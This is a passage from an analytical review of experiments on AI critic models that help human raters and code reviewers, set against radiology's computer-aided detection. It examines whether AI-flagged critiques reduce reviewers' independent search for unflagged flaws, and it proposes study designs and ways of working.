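A contractor who sees eight suggestions may accept some bad ones, so more criticisms do not necessarily mean more real flaws. To check, the people who had planted the flaws judged the contractors' criticisms. Contractors had found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critic and 27% without it, a difference of about two and a half standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The judges considered 71% of the criticisms valid with the critic and 73% without it, so contractors did not become noticeably less selective.

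McAleese and colleagues had contractors review code with CriticGPT. Other contractors then rated the reviews without knowing who had written them. For naturally occurring bugs, the raters preferred reviews by a contractor with CriticGPT to reviews by a contractor alone 60% of the time. They also rated the reviews written with CriticGPT as much more comprehensive, meaning less likely to miss a clear and severe problem.

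However, these joint reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The contractors helped by removing mistakes, as the joint reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. This result is common when the AI is better at the task than the person. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review which found that people add less to an AI's performance in those cases.

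McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers of all kinds that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to 6% of the "flawless" answers. This comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem. If it had done so for a quarter of all the answers, for example, the 24% would amount to 6% of the total.

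The critic helped much less in another of their experiments. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. Seeing critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers had sampled many solutions to obtain these pairs, and an early version of the critic could not spot the bugs that remained.

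This result is mildly reassuring about flaws that critiques don't flag. Contractors with critiques did slightly better than contractors without them, though the difference could be chance. We would expect them to do worse if critiques that miss the decisive bug made people much less careful. But the contractors knew that one solution in each pair was wrong, so they had a reason to keep looking that raters usually lack.

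### Do raters still look for flaws themselves?

In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, contractors assisted by a model adopted about as many of its critiques as unaided contractors wrote in total. The assisted contractors' total was about 50% higher, so they must have written only about half as many critiques of their own as the unaided contractors did.

That isn't necessarily neglect, because the same totals can arise with or without it. Suppose a contractor working alone would find ten flaws. With the critic, she adopts ten of its critiques and writes five more. If only five of the adopted critiques describe flaws she would have found alone, her own five can cover the rest, and she has overlooked nothing. But if all ten describe flaws she would have missed, she has overlooked five that she would have found alone.

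Saunders and colleagues also counted valid criticisms of flaws other than the planted one. Contractors made 0.24 of these per summary with the critic and 0.18 without it. But the first figure includes critiques adopted from the model, so the number of flaws that contractors found themselves could still have fallen.

Saunders and colleagues do not report how often contractors found the planted flaw when none of the model's critiques mentioned it. Other researchers may be able to work this out from the released data, which include the critiques that contractors saw, those they used or wrote, and descriptions of the planted flaws. The paper's margins of error suggest roughly 80 to 100 summaries with planted flaws in each group. The model's critiques will have missed only some of those flaws, so the data could reveal a large drop in detection but not a small one.

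CriticGPT's users behaved similarly. They often kept the critic's comments unchanged or deleted them, and added their own comments less often. We cannot tell whether they had stopped searching or had little to add, because contractors working alone also wrote few comments.

The most detailed evidence comes from Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted 48 flaws in 12 short programs, from duplicated code to errors in logic, and had 29 developers review the programs. The developers did some reviews from scratch, some starting from a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4, and some starting from a review that listed every planted flaw and no others. The researchers had written this last review themselves but told developers that it was automatic. They analysed 24 reviews of each kind, covering the same programs.

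| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws listed at the start (average) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Listed flaws that the developer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Flaws in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Flaws that the developer added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted flaws found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

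The fourth row is the third minus the second. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more flaws in total, but they added fewer of their own and found no more of the planted ones. The extra flaws were mostly minor. Two other developers scored severity from 1 to 3, and their scores averaged 2.2 for the planted flaws and 1.6 for ChatGPT's additional ones. One serious bug that ChatGPT missed was a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

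Tufano and colleagues conclude that developers focused on the places the AI had named and barely searched elsewhere. ChatGPT's reviews had already listed an average of 42% of the planted flaws, and the developers finished with 50%, which suggests they found few on their own.

We can roughly estimate what share of the unlisted flaws developers found. If they kept 89% of the planted flaws on ChatGPT's list, the same share they kept of listed flaws in general, the list would account for about 37 percentage points of the 50% of planted flaws they found. The other 13 points would have come from the 58% of planted flaws that were not on the list, so developers would have found about 22% of those.

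The paper does not report how many of these flaws the developers without an AI review found, so it is unclear whether 22% is a loss. If they found half of the planted flaws ChatGPT would have listed and half of the rest, the loss is 28 percentage points. But ChatGPT probably listed the easier ones. If developers working alone found 89% of the flaws ChatGPT would have listed, they must have found only 22% of the rest, and there was no loss. The calculation is approximate because it mixes an average with medians.

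The complete review gives a better indication because we know exactly what it covered. Developers working alone found about half of the four planted flaws in a typical program, so about 5.7 of the 7.7 flaws they found were other ones. Developers given the complete review added 5.6 flaws that were not on its list. On these averages, having a list of real flaws did not reduce how many others developers found. This is the best evidence against the prediction, although the other flaws were generally less serious than the planted ones and there were few reviews.

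The line counts in the table are harder to interpret. Each developer's review covered about as many lines with an AI review as without one, but different developers' reviews overlapped more. Some of this overlap would occur even if every developer had searched the whole program, because two people who keep the same AI comment will both have commented on the same line.

The overlap is still a concern when the reviews become training data. Raters' errors partly cancel out across many ratings when they miss different flaws, but raters who all start from the same critique are more likely to miss the same ones. This could cause the consistent new biases that McAleese and colleagues warned about.

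Even without AI, reviewers do not read all code equally carefully. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment in which 106 participants were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. In another experiment they cite, with 85 participants, existing comments helped reviewers find certain bugs they would otherwise have missed. A comment can therefore prompt a reviewer to look for similar problems as well as discourage further searching.

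### Time, confidence and preference

Critics did not save reviewers time in either experiment that compared times. Saunders and colleagues' contractors took slightly longer with the critic because they had more to write. Tufano's developers took an average of 42 minutes without an AI review, 56 with ChatGPT's review and 57 with the complete review, although the differences were not significant. Even correct comments take time to check. As with CAD, reviewers could pay less attention without finishing sooner.

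Reviewers' confidence may not reflect how many flaws they found, either. On a scale from 1 to 5, the developers' average confidence was 3.5 without an AI review, 3.7 with ChatGPT's review and 3.8 with the complete review, and these differences were again not significant. The developers who had usually found every planted flaw were therefore hardly more confident than those who had found half.

Some later studies took place in real workplaces but measured what reviewers prefer. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar with two versions of an AI reviewer. One presented its review at the start, and the other answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred getting the review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. They may have good reasons, but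 their preference doesn't show what flaws they missed.

### When the AI is wrong

Unlike the early experimenters, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind report raters' accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. They also compare several ways of presenting the AI's help and retest the raters after practice.

The task was to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. For each sentence, an AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the assistant 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the assistant's confidence. The assistant judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone.

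The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. It was right about only 60.5% of these, so raters had good reason to use their own judgment. One group worked alone and nine others saw different parts of the assistant's output, with about 72 people in each group. The table compares seven of the nine with the unaided raters. Entries without a percentage show the result of the paper's significance test.

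| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Verdict only | Better | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% (better) | Worse |
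| The same, with confidence | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments with verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning along with its verdict improved most when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. If their accuracy was about the same, the raters who saw the reasoning must have been right on only 40% to 47% of the sentences the AI got wrong. The researchers had warned them in several places that the AI could be mistaken.

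Two kinds of help, the quotations and the verdict alone, improved accuracy when the AI was right without significantly reducing it when the AI was wrong. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw the quotations were slightly more accurate than unaided raters, while those who saw only the verdict were somewhat less accurate. Only the quotations significantly raised overall accuracy on these sentences, from 69.3% for unaided raters to 73.3%. The paper's figures are not entirely consistent, because the unaided results in the table imply an overall accuracy of about 67%. This discrepancy matters little for the large effects of reasoning, but it is a reason to give little weight to the small rise from 61.5% to 64.0%.

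These results weaken the argument that raters' ability to check a critic's comments makes it safer than CAD. The AI's reasoning gave raters more to check than a bare verdict, but they followed it even when it was wrong. Another Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), had warned that a rater who gets the answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI, which could remove the benefit of having a person involved.

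The experiment still does not test how people handle flaws that a critic fails to flag. The assistant could err by accepting a false sentence or rejecting a true one. Only the first error resembles a critic missing a flaw, and Jain and colleagues do not separate the two. The assistant also gave an explicit verdict on each sentence, which is more like the suggested categories in Dratsch's mammography experiment than like a critic saying nothing about part of a long answer.

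The selection of sentences also matters. People who often follow an assistant that is right 60% of the time will make many mistakes. Following it just as often on all 1,918 sentences would do much less harm, because the assistant was usually right. Over the whole set, raters who had the assistant's help did better than raters without it, but no better than the assistant alone.

### What happens as raters improve

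Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with the same pool of raters, by then more practiced. Unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped on the sentences where the assistant was least confident. Raters who saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence now did significantly worse overall than raters working alone. Their odds of a correct answer were about 27% lower, which would lower a rater's accuracy from 75% to about 69%.

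This fits the prediction that strong raters have more to lose, but does not test it directly, because the researchers compared the same pool at two times rather than strong and weak individuals. Some of the improvement may also have come from weaker raters dropping out. Even so, a company that finds that a critic helps new raters should not assume that the benefit will last.

Jain and colleagues got their best results by accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise using the majority verdict of several raters. This method was right 89.3% of the time with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

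Some of the last two points of improvement may come from practice rather than the quotations, because many of the raters who saw the quotations had taken part before. In the later round, the same method reached 90.3% with practised raters who were unaided. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to make the result look better than it would be on new sentences.

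### The test that is missing

None of these experiments combines known flaws, an unaided group, and separate results for flagged and unflagged flaws. Saunders and Tufano used planted flaws and an unaided group but did not report results for flagged and unflagged flaws separately. Jain and colleagues split their results by whether the verdict was right, not by whether a flaw was flagged.

A simple version would use outputs with one known flaw each, and pair each output with a critique that flags its flaw. Some raters would see the full critique, some would see it without that comment, and some would see no critique. The same flaw would be flagged for some raters but not for others, so differences in how hard the flaws are to spot could not explain the result.

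Removing comments is somewhat artificial, because a real critic mostly misses flaws that are hard to find. Researchers should therefore also include flaws that the critic missed on its own, and compare how raters do on those with and without its critique. They should leave some critiques with no comments and others with only misplaced ones, to test whether an empty critique does more harm than a distracting one. One of ChatGPT's reviews in Tufano's experiment reported no flaws, but only a couple of developers can have seen it.

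Raters should also have to say what is wrong. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out that most research on helping people oversee AI checks only whether people reach the right verdict. A rater may reject a bad answer because of a harmless detail, just as some readers in the British mammography trial recalled a woman with cancer because of the wrong spot. The researchers have published five datasets in which experts identified the errors in long answers about medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. These answers could provide more varied flaws than the short programs and summaries used in the early experiments.

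The number of judgements required depends on the size of the loss. Suppose that raters without the critic find a share p₁ of the unflagged flaws and raters with it find a share p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgements. If unaided raters find half of the flaws, this gives the following numbers.

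| Share found with the critic | Loss | Judgements needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 points, as in Drew's letter search | 55 |
| 40% | 10 points | 385 |
| 43% | 7 points, as in Taplin's experiment | about 800 |
| 48% | 2 points, as in the British trial | about 9,800 |

The 24 reviews in each group of Tufano's experiment contained about 96 planted flaws, and ChatGPT had left about 56 of them unflagged. With so few unflagged flaws, even a perfect analysis could reliably detect only a loss of about 25 points or more. Tufano and colleagues warn that their study may have been too small.

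Only judgements of unflagged flaws count towards these totals. If each output contains one flaw and the critic flags three-quarters of them, researchers would need 1,540 reviews per group to collect 385 such judgements. Deliberately removing comments avoids most of the extra reviews.

Judgements by the same rater are not fully independent either, because some people are better than others at finding flaws. If each rater judged ten unflagged flaws and the correlation between those judgements were 0.1, the required number would rise from 385 to about 730, a factor of 1.9 (1 + 9 × 0.1). Using the same flaw many times has a similar effect, so the test also needs many different flaws.

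McAleese's contractors typically took fifty minutes per review. At that rate, 730 reviews per group would take each group about 600 hours, which is expensive but feasible for a company that already pays people to do this work.

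## Which ways of working keep reviewers searching beyond the marks?

Readers seem less likely to overlook unmarked targets if they search before they see the marks, or if a mark appears only when they ask about a particular spot. But most of the evidence comes from students, and with both methods the marks help readers somewhat less with marked targets. There is less support for grading the marks by strength or warning readers that the software makes mistakes. The evidence for raters who work with an AI critic is mostly indirect.

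### Searching before the marks appear

The approved way to use CAD was to search the mammogram unaided before looking at the marks. Readers in Alberdi's 2004 experiment were told to do this, but still did worse on unmarked cancers than the comparison group. One possible reason is that people search less carefully when they know marks will follow.

Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested this by having 52 non-experts each search 100 artificial images for clusters of microcalcifications, both with and without CAD. Eye tracking of 48 participants showed that they covered significantly less of the image before the marks appeared than when no marks would follow. The reported test statistic implies that the average reduction was about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the individual changes (5.48/√48), so roughly four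 in five participants probably covered less.

However, they found about as many of the unmarked targets with CAD as without it. They may have skipped areas that seldom contained a target, or made up for the shorter first search once the marks appeared. Also, the targets were calcifications, while most cancers that real CAD leaves unmarked are masses. The shorter first search still supports the objection to sequential studies such as Freer and Ulissey's.

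Readers may search more carefully if they have to record a verdict before they see the marks. Psychologists at the University of Warwick tested this in 2022 with 20 people who had no medical training. The task was like the one in Kunar's earlier experiments, with the same shares of correct, misplaced and missing red boxes. Each condition had 1,000 images, and 10% of them contained a cancer. In one condition, the boxes were visible from the start. In the other, participants recorded a verdict, saw any boxes, and then confirmed or changed their answer.

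Participants missed 21% of the cancers when they recorded a verdict before seeing the boxes and 29% when the boxes were visible from the start, with no significant difference in false alarms. Nearly all of the clear improvement was on images with a misplaced box, and the difference on images with no box was not significant. But participants missed more of the correctly marked cancers when they recorded a verdict first, 11% compared with 6%.

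Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what share of the targets the aid marks. If the overall figures are simple averages of the three kinds of image, recording a verdict first reduced misses on the other two kinds by about 14.5 percentage points. The five points lost on correctly marked cancers would cancel that gain if the aid marked about 74% of the cancers (5m = 14.5(1 − m)). Above that share, people would catch more by seeing the boxes immediately, and a good AI critic could easily exceed it.

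Participants only had to say whether a cancer was present, so someone who overlooked the cancer but believed a misplaced box would have been marked correct. They spent an average of 1.25 seconds on the first verdict and 0.52 seconds on the second, which left little time for another search. But believing the boxes is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because misplaced boxes caused no more false alarms on healthy images than they did when visible from the start.

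### Do professionals change a recorded verdict?

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven of them saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded provisional diagnoses first and could then revise them.

| | AI output from the start | AI output after a provisional diagnosis |
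|---|---|---|
| Findings reported, where the AI had flagged them | 71% | 65% |
| Findings reported, where the AI had not flagged them | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy over all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Average time per image | 191 seconds | 189 seconds |
| Images where the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Radiologists who first recorded their own diagnoses agreed less with the AI's flags. On unflagged findings the difference was not significant, but the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference there, because the AI was usually right not to flag a finding and missed only about 16 of the 91 that were present.

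The eight radiologists changed just 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses, or 5% of those that differed from the AI's. In 47 cases they added a finding that the AI had flagged. In 18 they dropped one that it had not flagged, which the rules for CAD in mammography forbid. The AI alone was 94% accurate, so it was probably right in some of the cases where they kept their own diagnosis.

Radiologists have also ignored CAD's marks, more than two-thirds of them in the study *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012). Having reviewers record a verdict before they see the marks may make this worse, since people are reluctant to reopen a decision they have already made.

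Fogliato and colleagues review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In one, people relied less on wrong advice if they first committed to their own answer. Another found only marginal gains in accuracy, and a third found no difference. Most participants in this research were not professionals. Overall, recording a verdict first makes people more independent of the aid, but it does not reliably make them more accurate.

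### Marks on request

Another approach is to hide each mark until the reader asks about that spot. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, Samulski, Hupse and colleagues (2010) built a workstation on which readers clicked on a place they found suspicious. If CAD had marked it, the workstation showed the mark's outline and a score for how likely the place was to be malignant.

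Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists with some skill in reading mammograms each read 120 cases with and without this system. Forty of the cases had a cancer that radiologists had missed at the original screening. The researchers measured the share of cancers that readers located correctly, averaged over false-positive rates of up to 10%.

| | Without CAD | With marks on request |
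|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% |
| Non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% |
| All nine readers | 25.1% | 34.8% |

The overall improvement was significant, but the non-radiologists contributed most of it. Three of the four radiologists improved, and the fourth's score fell from 30.2% to 25.7%. Radiologists took slightly longer with the system, 72.8 seconds per case compared with 70.0 without it.

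When marks appeared only on request, readers left an average of 274 of the 546 false marks hidden. But an average of five of the 41 correct marks also stayed hidden, and readers did not report the cancers there. Ordinary CAD would have shown them those places. Marks on request therefore help readers judge a lesion they have already noticed, but not find one they have overlooked, which was CAD's original purpose.

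*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) then compared this system's marks on request with ordinary CAD marks. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases with both. Their average score for locating cancers at low false-positive rates was 0.57 unaided and 0.62 with marks on request. Ordinary marks left the score unchanged. The unaided score came from the readings just before the ordinary marks appeared, when readers may already have been less thorough. Some of the rise could therefore reflect a low baseline, but that would not explain why readers scored higher with marks on request than with ordinary ones.

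Neither of these studies reports separate results for cancers that CAD left unmarked. The best evidence on unmarked targets comes from *Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020), which used another search for the letter T. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, 30 students first searched with ordinary marks. They were much less likely to find a target if the aid had not marked it, especially when 10% of the images contained a target rather than 50%.

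A second group of 31 students saw the aid's opinion of an item only after selecting it. They did no worse on targets the aid missed. The aid improved their results slightly when targets were rare but not when they were common. The comparison between the two kinds of aid is indirect because different people used each one.

Showing marks only on request probably works because students cannot tell at a glance that the aid has marked nothing, so they have no reason to stop early. They could still dismiss a real target after clicking on it and getting no mark. The result suggests this was uncommon in the letter task, but it may happen more often with ambiguous lesions.

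Readers who can choose whether to see the marks may not ask for them. In one version of the Warwick psychologists' experiment, 19 participants could choose to see all the boxes on an image after giving a first verdict, but they did so for only 34% of images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes were visible from the start, although their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. Drew's students had more reason to consult the aid because they earned points for good results.

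### Graded marks

Marks could also show how strong the software's evidence is. In 2016, some of the researchers who ran the original letter search tested graded marks in three experiments, each with 12 to 15 non-experts. Participants had to pick out a reddish cluster of dots among six clusters. An all-or-nothing aid ringed 90% of the targets and 10% of the other clusters. A graded aid ringed every cluster, using a stronger colour where the evidence for a target was stronger.

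Participants distinguished targets from other clusters better with graded marks than with all-or-nothing marks, although the advantage was weak in the second experiment. Whether the all-or-nothing aid was strict (marking 80% of targets and 5% of other clusters) or lenient (marking 95% and 20%) made no detectable difference in that experiment. In the third experiment, people also did better when the researchers graded only the marks above the usual threshold. Some mammography software already does this by varying the size of its marks.

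However, the screen held only six clusters, so participants had little searching to do. The experiments show that grading helps people weigh an aid's evidence, but not that it keeps them searching unmarked areas. The aid also had more to add than CAD does, because its evidence, unlike CAD's, was independent of what participants could see.

Showing the strength of the evidence next to a flag may not stop reviewers from relying on the flag. The radiologists in Fogliato's study saw the AI's confidence as a percentage, along with a flag on any finding at 60% or above. Those who saw the output from the start reported 48% of the findings with a confidence of 60% to 65%, but only 20% of those between 55% and 59%. The evidence for the unflagged findings was almost as strong, so the flag probably had a large influence. The gap was smaller among radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the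 output, who reported 40% and 25% of these findings.

### Warning readers about mistakes

Warnings are easy to give, but the Warwick experiments suggest they have little effect. In 2023 the psychologists published three experiments, each with 40 untrained participants. Half of the participants read that the boxes help people find cancers, and the other half read that the boxes could make them miss a cancer. The warning made no difference in the first experiment.

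In the second experiment, the researchers told one group to use the boxes and the other to ignore them because they were often wrong. The group told to ignore the boxes missed fewer of the cancers on images with a misplaced box (p = 0.04) and raised fewer false alarms. They missed no more of the correctly marked cancers, probably because a bright red box is hard to ignore whatever the instructions. But they did no better on images with no box. When the researchers repeated the test with cancers in only 10% of images, the warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers.

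Every participant in the second experiment read something either for or against the boxes, so the warning's apparent benefit may partly reflect harm from telling the other group to rely on them. That possibility matters for companies that introduce an aid with enthusiastic training. A warning is unlikely to stop reviewers from missing unmarked targets, particularly where targets are rare. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters also followed the AI's wrong verdicts despite several warnings.

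### What raters could do

The corresponding options for raters differ in how much direct evidence there is for them.

| Way of working | Tested or proposed? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The critique is on the form from the start | Tested, but without separate results for unflagged flaws | May discourage further search |
| The critique appears after raters save their own notes | Tested only in related tasks | Raters may dismiss correct comments |
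| The critic comments on a passage when the rater asks | Tested at work for preference, not for flaws found | No help with passages the rater never asks about |
| The critique lists what the critic did not check | Proposed | Raters need time to check those things |
| A second rater works without the critic | Proposed, though researchers have tested combining several raters | A second full review |

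CriticGPT's users worked in the first of these ways. A small experiment in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) shows how a shared critique might affect several raters at once. Four people rated a conference paper from the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four raters' agreement is not evidence of accuracy, and some of it was inevitable because they shared a critique. One reviewer who went back to the paper worried that the critique might be biased, but the AI gave its own critique an 8 and found nothing wrong with it.

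Saving notes first is the closest equivalent to second-reader use and to the safety net in the German PRAIM study. Two studies have tested AI feedback in scientific peer review, although in both the AI commented on the reviewer's report, not directly on the paper. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) cites a large randomized study at a 2025 machine-learning conference, where AI feedback led reviewers to revise their reports. But in *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), many reviewers found the feedback too general and ignored it, and one resented getting criticism after he had finished his draft.

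Raters who save their notes first may therefore get less help from the critic on the flaws it flags, as the Warwick participants and Fogliato's radiologists seem to have. A company could reduce this loss by requiring raters to accept or reject each comment and give a reason. Fogliato and colleagues suggest something similar for radiologists who disagree with the AI on a critical finding. This step would take extra time, and they caution that such requirements can make people less willing to use the aid.

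Saved notes would also let the company see which flaws raters find before they read the critique. But Du-Crow's participants searched less when they expected marks, and raters might write less thorough notes when they expect a critique. One untested solution is to withhold the critique from a random share of outputs without telling raters in advance which ones. Withholding critiques from a fifth of outputs would lower average detection by 3.6 percentage points at the rates that Saunders and colleagues found in their experiment (45% with critiques and 27% without), unless more careful searching made up the difference.

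A critic could also state what it did not check, for example that it did not run the code or compare a summary with its source. This is more useful than a general warning because it tells the rater where to look. Berbaum's 2007 experiment offers some indirect support. The software searched chest X-rays only for nodules, and when it marked nothing, readers did no worse on other abnormalities. But a critic can list only the gaps that its designers know about or the model can identify. Raters might also take the list as a sign that everything else is sound.

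The last option, a second rater who never sees the critique, does not require changing how the first rater searches. To estimate the benefit, we can return to the example based on Drew's letter search, with 75 flagged flaws and 25 unflagged ones. A rater with the critic misses 3% of the flagged flaws and 44% of the unflagged ones, while a rater without it misses 19% of each kind. The results below assume that the two raters' errors are independent and that a flaw counts as caught when either rater reports it.

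| Pair of raters | Flagged flaws missed by both | Unflagged flaws missed by both | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with the critic | 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Both without the critic | 2.7 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| One with and one without | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The mixed pair, in which only one rater uses the critic, misses about half as many flaws as the pair in which both do. The real gain would be smaller, because some flaws are hard for everyone. The gain also depends on how many flaws raters catch without the critic. If they catch only 30%, and using the critic halves their detection of unflagged flaws to 15%, the mixed pair misses 16.5 flaws, compared with 18.1 when both use the critic.

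Combining raters' verdicts has worked in practice, but it takes a lot of rater time. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, using the majority verdict of unaided raters raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, but required an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. For code reviews like those of McAleese's contractors, each additional reviewer would need about fifty minutes per answer. Giving a tenth of the answers to a second rater without the critic would add only five minutes per answer on average. This would catch few of the unflagged flaws in the other nine-tenths, but the company could use it to estimate how many flaws its raters are missing.
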